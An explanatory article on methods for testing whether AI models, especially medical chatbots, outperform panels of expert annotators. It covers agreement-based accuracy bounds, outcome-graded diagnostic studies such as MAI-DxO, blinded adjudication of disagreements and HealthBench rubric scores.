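If three annotators agree pairwise 75% of the time, the *large-panel bound* on their average accuracy is $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. Xu and colleagues treat this bound as an approximation because annotators may differ in accuracy. For example, if two of the three were always right and the third tossed a coin, average pairwise agreement would be 67% and the bound would be 0.82, which is below their average accuracy of 0.83.

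The *strict bound* holds for any mixture of annotators. It averages over every pairing of the $K$ annotators, including each one with themselves:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the label from annotator $i$. Three annotators make nine pairings. Three of those are self-pairings, with agreement of 1, and the other six have agreement of 0.75:

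$$U = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.75}{9}} = 0.91$$

The self-pairings add less and less as the panel grows, so the two bounds converge.

The rate at which the model matches the annotators' combined label is a lower limit on its true accuracy. The proof needs a second assumption, that when the combined label is wrong, the model gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. The model then has at least as many correct answers as matches on those cases, and on the rest every match is a correct answer.

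A model that matches the combined label 90% of the time exceeds the large-panel bound of 0.87 but not the strict bound of 0.91. The evaluator also has to allow for chance variation in the sample. By Xu and colleagues' formula, even the easier comparison, with 0.87, needs about 4,000 cases, each labelled by all three annotators, for 95% confidence.

They checked the assumptions on a task with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour in each of 100 computer-generated images of scattered shapes, then the most common shape in each of another 100. The workers were right 84% of the time on colours and 54% on shapes. When one worker was right, another was right 85% of the time on colours and 59% on shapes, so their correct answers were positively correlated. The second assumption also held. When the human label for a shape was wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89%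 of the time and the weaker one 58%. But those models had little opportunity to pick up the workers' mistakes, because they had learned to detect objects in generated images and not to imitate the workers. A chatbot trained on doctors' labels has much more opportunity to pick up the doctors' mistakes.

On real language tasks, the method certified some models that now look primitive. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators' labels gave a large-panel bound of 87.9% and a strict bound of 90.4%. OpenAI's 2018 language model matched the combined labels 89.9% of the time, passing only the large-panel bound. A model called SemBERT reached 91.9% and passed both. On rating the sentiment of film reviews in five categories, the best model reached 59.1%, well below the large-panel bound of 66.0%.

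### Where the certificate breaks down

Shared errors make annotators agree more often, which raises the annotators' upper limit. That limit is still valid, but it is harder for a model to pass. Shared errors can invalidate the model's lower limit, however, because a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes gets credit for repeating them.

This can reverse the conclusion. The three annotators who agree pairwise 75% of the time could all be wrong on the same 15% of yes-or-no cases and each err at random on about 18% of the rest. Each would then be right just under 70% of the time, and their majority about 78%. A model that repeats all of the majority's mistakes and adds its own on another 10% of cases would match the majority 90% of the time. That passes the large-panel bound, which suggests that the model is more accurate than the average annotator, but its true accuracy would be 68%,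 slightly lower than the average annotator's.

Even when every assumption holds, the certificate compares the model with the average annotator, not the panel. If the three annotators' errors were independent, 75% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time and their majority vote about 94%. A certified accuracy of 90% is therefore higher than any one annotator's accuracy but lower than the majority vote's. A program that only returned the majority vote would also receive the certificate, with a perfect score.

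Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels, where possible, to test their assumptions. For a medical chatbot, that advice may matter more than the theorem. The useful cases would be those the panel got wrong, because the second assumption concerns only those. An evaluator who has found them can also compare the model with the panel directly.

### Grading against the diagnosis that turned out to be right

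The most direct way to show that a model exceeds its panel is to compare both with an answer that neither supplied, such as a pathology result or the patient's later outcome. Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, is a recent example. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases that ended in admission, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

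*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint on the system, explains how the test worked and how correct answers were determined. The person or system being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what was requested. If they order a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test didn't lead toward the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

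The reference standard was the diagnosis in the published case, and no panel voted on it for the study. Two doctors can describe one disease in different words, so grading required a judgment about which answers were close enough. Nori and colleagues used another language model, o3, to grade the answers with a five-point rubric that physicians had written. A 5 meant the same diagnosis or a more specific version of it. A 4 meant the right disease with a minor detail missing, such that treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 meant the right general category with a serious error, such as the wrong cause or site. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as correct.

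The best version of the system in the preprint also ran on o3, so the grader may have favoured answers like its own. Microsoft's physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with the model grader on five of the 112, and thought it too strict in four of those. Kappa for agreement between the physicians and the grader was 0.70 on the system's answers and 0.87 on the doctors'. With so few disagreements, grading errors can't explain a 47-point gap.

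The choice of comparison group is a bigger concern. In the preprint, 21 generalists worked without search engines or colleagues and got 19.9% of the cases right. The *Science* study's physicians had reference materials and got 36.1%. Hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or teams, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the study included neither. The result shows that the system beats individual generalists at finding a hidden fact, but it doesn't show whether the system beats a panel of the right specialists. Nori and colleagues also ask whether hospital teams would be the better comparison.

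The cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The system's performance also comes mostly from the underlying models. According to UA.News, GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% on the hard cases, and Microsoft's software, which has a model play several doctors with different roles, added about four percentage points.

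An earlier *Science* study tested an OpenAI model on records from real patients at a Boston emergency department. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission, giving it only what the doctors had known at the time. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. Using real records avoids some of the artificiality of published puzzles, though the model and the physicians saw only text, not the patient.

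Knowing the true diagnosis is enough to grade only part of a doctor's work, because someone can name the right disease and still order the wrong scan. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison in primary care, had physician reviewers rate the tests and first treatment separately from the diagnosis, on a scale from "excellent" to "very poor". A plan counted as adequate if it covered the essential investigations or basic therapy. For these ratings, the reviewers' opinion is again the answer key. UA.News reports that Microsoft plans to run its system alongside normal care for consenting patients in Boston and compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions. That comparison alone also won't show who was right when the two differ.

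### Sending the disagreements to fresh experts

If outcomes aren't available, the evaluator can ask new experts to judge the cases where the model and the panel disagree. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and the cases where they agree don't affect which is more accurate.

If the key is right on 896 of 1,000 questions and the model is right on 950, with independent errors, they should differ on about 144 questions. The model is right on 99 of these and the key on 45. That difference of 54 is the model's whole lead, so the evaluator needs good answers to only those 144 questions instead of all 1,000.

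The reviewers should not know which answer came from the model and which from the panel. An evaluator can put both answers into the same format, shuffle their order and remove phrases typical of chatbots. The reviewers also shouldn't have served on the original panel, since people tend to defend an answer they have already given.

Blinding doesn't help if the new experts share the panel's mistakes. Reviewers who judged 80% of the disputed questions correctly, whether the model or the panel was right, would favour the model on 88 of the 144 and correctly rank it above the panel. Suppose instead that the reviewers trained at the same schools as the panel, repeat half of its mistakes, and judge correctly 90% of the disputes it got right. They would favour the model on only 54 of the 144 and wrongly rank the panel higher, even in a careful and fully blinded review. The evaluator can guard against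 this by choosing reviewers with different training or better information, such as a cardiologist for the chest-tightness message or a doctor who can see the patient's later test results.

If the evaluator corrects the key only where it conflicts with the model, the model's new score will be too high, because every correction raises it while mistakes shared by the model and the key stay in place. It is safer to report how often reviewers sided with the model and how often with the key, and to have them check a random sample of the agreements as well. One reviewer isn't enough, as the disputed asthma case in the ChatGPT Health study showed.

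### Letting experts read the model's reasons

A model that uses evidence the experts missed may look wrong to them until they see its reasoning. KIOS gives the example of a hospital patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI found a history of lupus in the patient's records. Lupus can cause inflammation of the heart, and that turned out to be the explanation. A reviewer who saw only the model's conclusion might have marked it wrong, but one who also saw the reason could have checked it against the records.

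Explanations help most when a finding is hard to spot but easy to check, like an overlooked fracture on an X-ray. When experts all see a cloudy area but disagree about what it is, an explanation can persuade the reader without offering anything to verify, and chatbots write fluent explanations for wrong answers too.

An evaluator can measure how much persuasion is worth by using cases with known answers. Some experts who disagree with the right answer read an argument for it, and some who disagree with a wrong answer read an argument for that. Suppose the arguments for right answers convert 70% of the doubters and those for wrong answers convert 40%. If the model and an expert are equally likely to be right before the expert reads anything, a conversion raises the probability that the model is right only to

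$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.40} = 0.64$$

If wrong arguments persuaded as many people as right ones, the fact that someone was persuaded would not be evidence that the model was right. A study that reports how many doctors changed their minds, without comparing how often right and wrong arguments persuade them, can't distinguish a knowledgeable model from a persuasive one.

### Asking experts to improve the answer

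Evaluators can also ask experts to improve the model's reply. If qualified people try hard and can't, the reply may be as good as anything they could produce. OpenAI did this for HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors could improve replies from the September 2024 models but not those from the April 2025 models.

This is evidence that the newer replies were hard to improve by HealthBench's measure, but weaker evidence that they were actually hard to improve. Judging by the planted-error experiments, a doctor who corrected a dangerous dose would probably have gained no points for it. Cutting a reply from ten paragraphs to three might help a frightened user but would risk losing points for completeness. As The Decoder also notes, doctors don't usually write chat-style replies, so some may have been unsure what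 a good edit looked like.

A better version would have other doctors compare the original and edited replies without knowing which is which. The evaluator could also plant errors in some replies before the editors see them. If the editors leave most of these errors uncorrected, their failure to improve the other replies may be due to haste or too much trust in the model.

OpenAI's later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, gave the human side better conditions. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, explains that OpenAI matched each task to a physician in the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and the internet but no AI. The scoring also subtracted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which removes some of the reward for length. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, still came out ahead:

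| Task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | Physicians | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations about care | 51.0 | 42.7 | about 51 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 56.3 | 58.1 |

The clinical product's lead over the physicians is widest in writing. GPT-5.4 without the product did about as well as the physicians there, so that part of the lead probably comes more from how OpenAI set up the product than from medical knowledge. On the difficult questions that physicians had asked in their work, as opposed to questions meant to trip the model up, OpenMFM reports a statistical tie.

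These scores compare the model with one physician at a time. Other physicians wrote the rubrics, and a reply that met all their criteria would score 100. A specialist with unlimited time who scores 42.7 on consultations has omitted or expressed differently more than half of what colleagues gave points for. The model missed slightly less. It outscored the individual physicians, but a rubric can't show that a model exceeds the standard its writers set.

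### Exceeding a panel on a judgment question

All of this assumes that there is a fact the panel can get wrong. When the ten doctors consider how firmly to tell the user to go to hospital, there may be no fact beyond their judgment for a model to get right, so a claim that it exceeded them must mean something else.

One way a model could exceed its panel is by knowing more about the facts behind the judgment. Suppose the six doctors who answered "today" assumed that about one such user in 200 has an acute coronary syndrome, and would have chosen the emergency department if the figure were one in 30. Among the Dutch callers in the 2026 study, the figure was about one in 22, though they had riskier symptoms than most. A model with a better estimate for this user could recommend something different while accepting the doctors' view of how many wasted trips are tolerable. The evaluator can check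 the estimate against outcomes and leave the trade-off to the doctors.

A model can also apply the doctors' standard more evenly than they do, as Goldberg's formula did. If the panel agrees to send people to hospital whenever the risk is above 3%, a tired doctor may still let some of them wait. An evaluator can test for consistency by presenting the same case several times with irrelevant details changed. Consistency is an improvement only if the rule is good, and Chignell and colleagues' warning also applies, since a doctor who breaks the rule for an unusual patient may have a reason that the panel didn't think of.

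Finally, the doctors might read the chatbot's reply and prefer it to their own. For example, a reply that makes the advice depend on the 12-hour limit might satisfy most of them even though they split over a single label. If good advice is whatever informed practitioners would endorse on reflection, a model could exceed a panel only in this sense, by matching the panel's considered opinion better than its first votes did. The comparison should be blinded, with the doctors' own answers rewritten in the same style.

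Someone who regards consensus as professional custom can make a bolder claim, that the model weighs risks better than doctors do, perhaps because it gives more weight to what patients want. No panel of doctors can confirm that. Evaluators could get some of the evidence by asking patients which risks they would accept, before those patients know how their own case will turn out. But patients disagree with one another, as the three psychiatrists did. A chatbot that followed Expert C's rule about disclaimers more faithfully than C did would still lose marks from Expert A, so a developer who claims that the chatbot has surpassed the psychiatrists would have to say which psychiatrist's standard it met.
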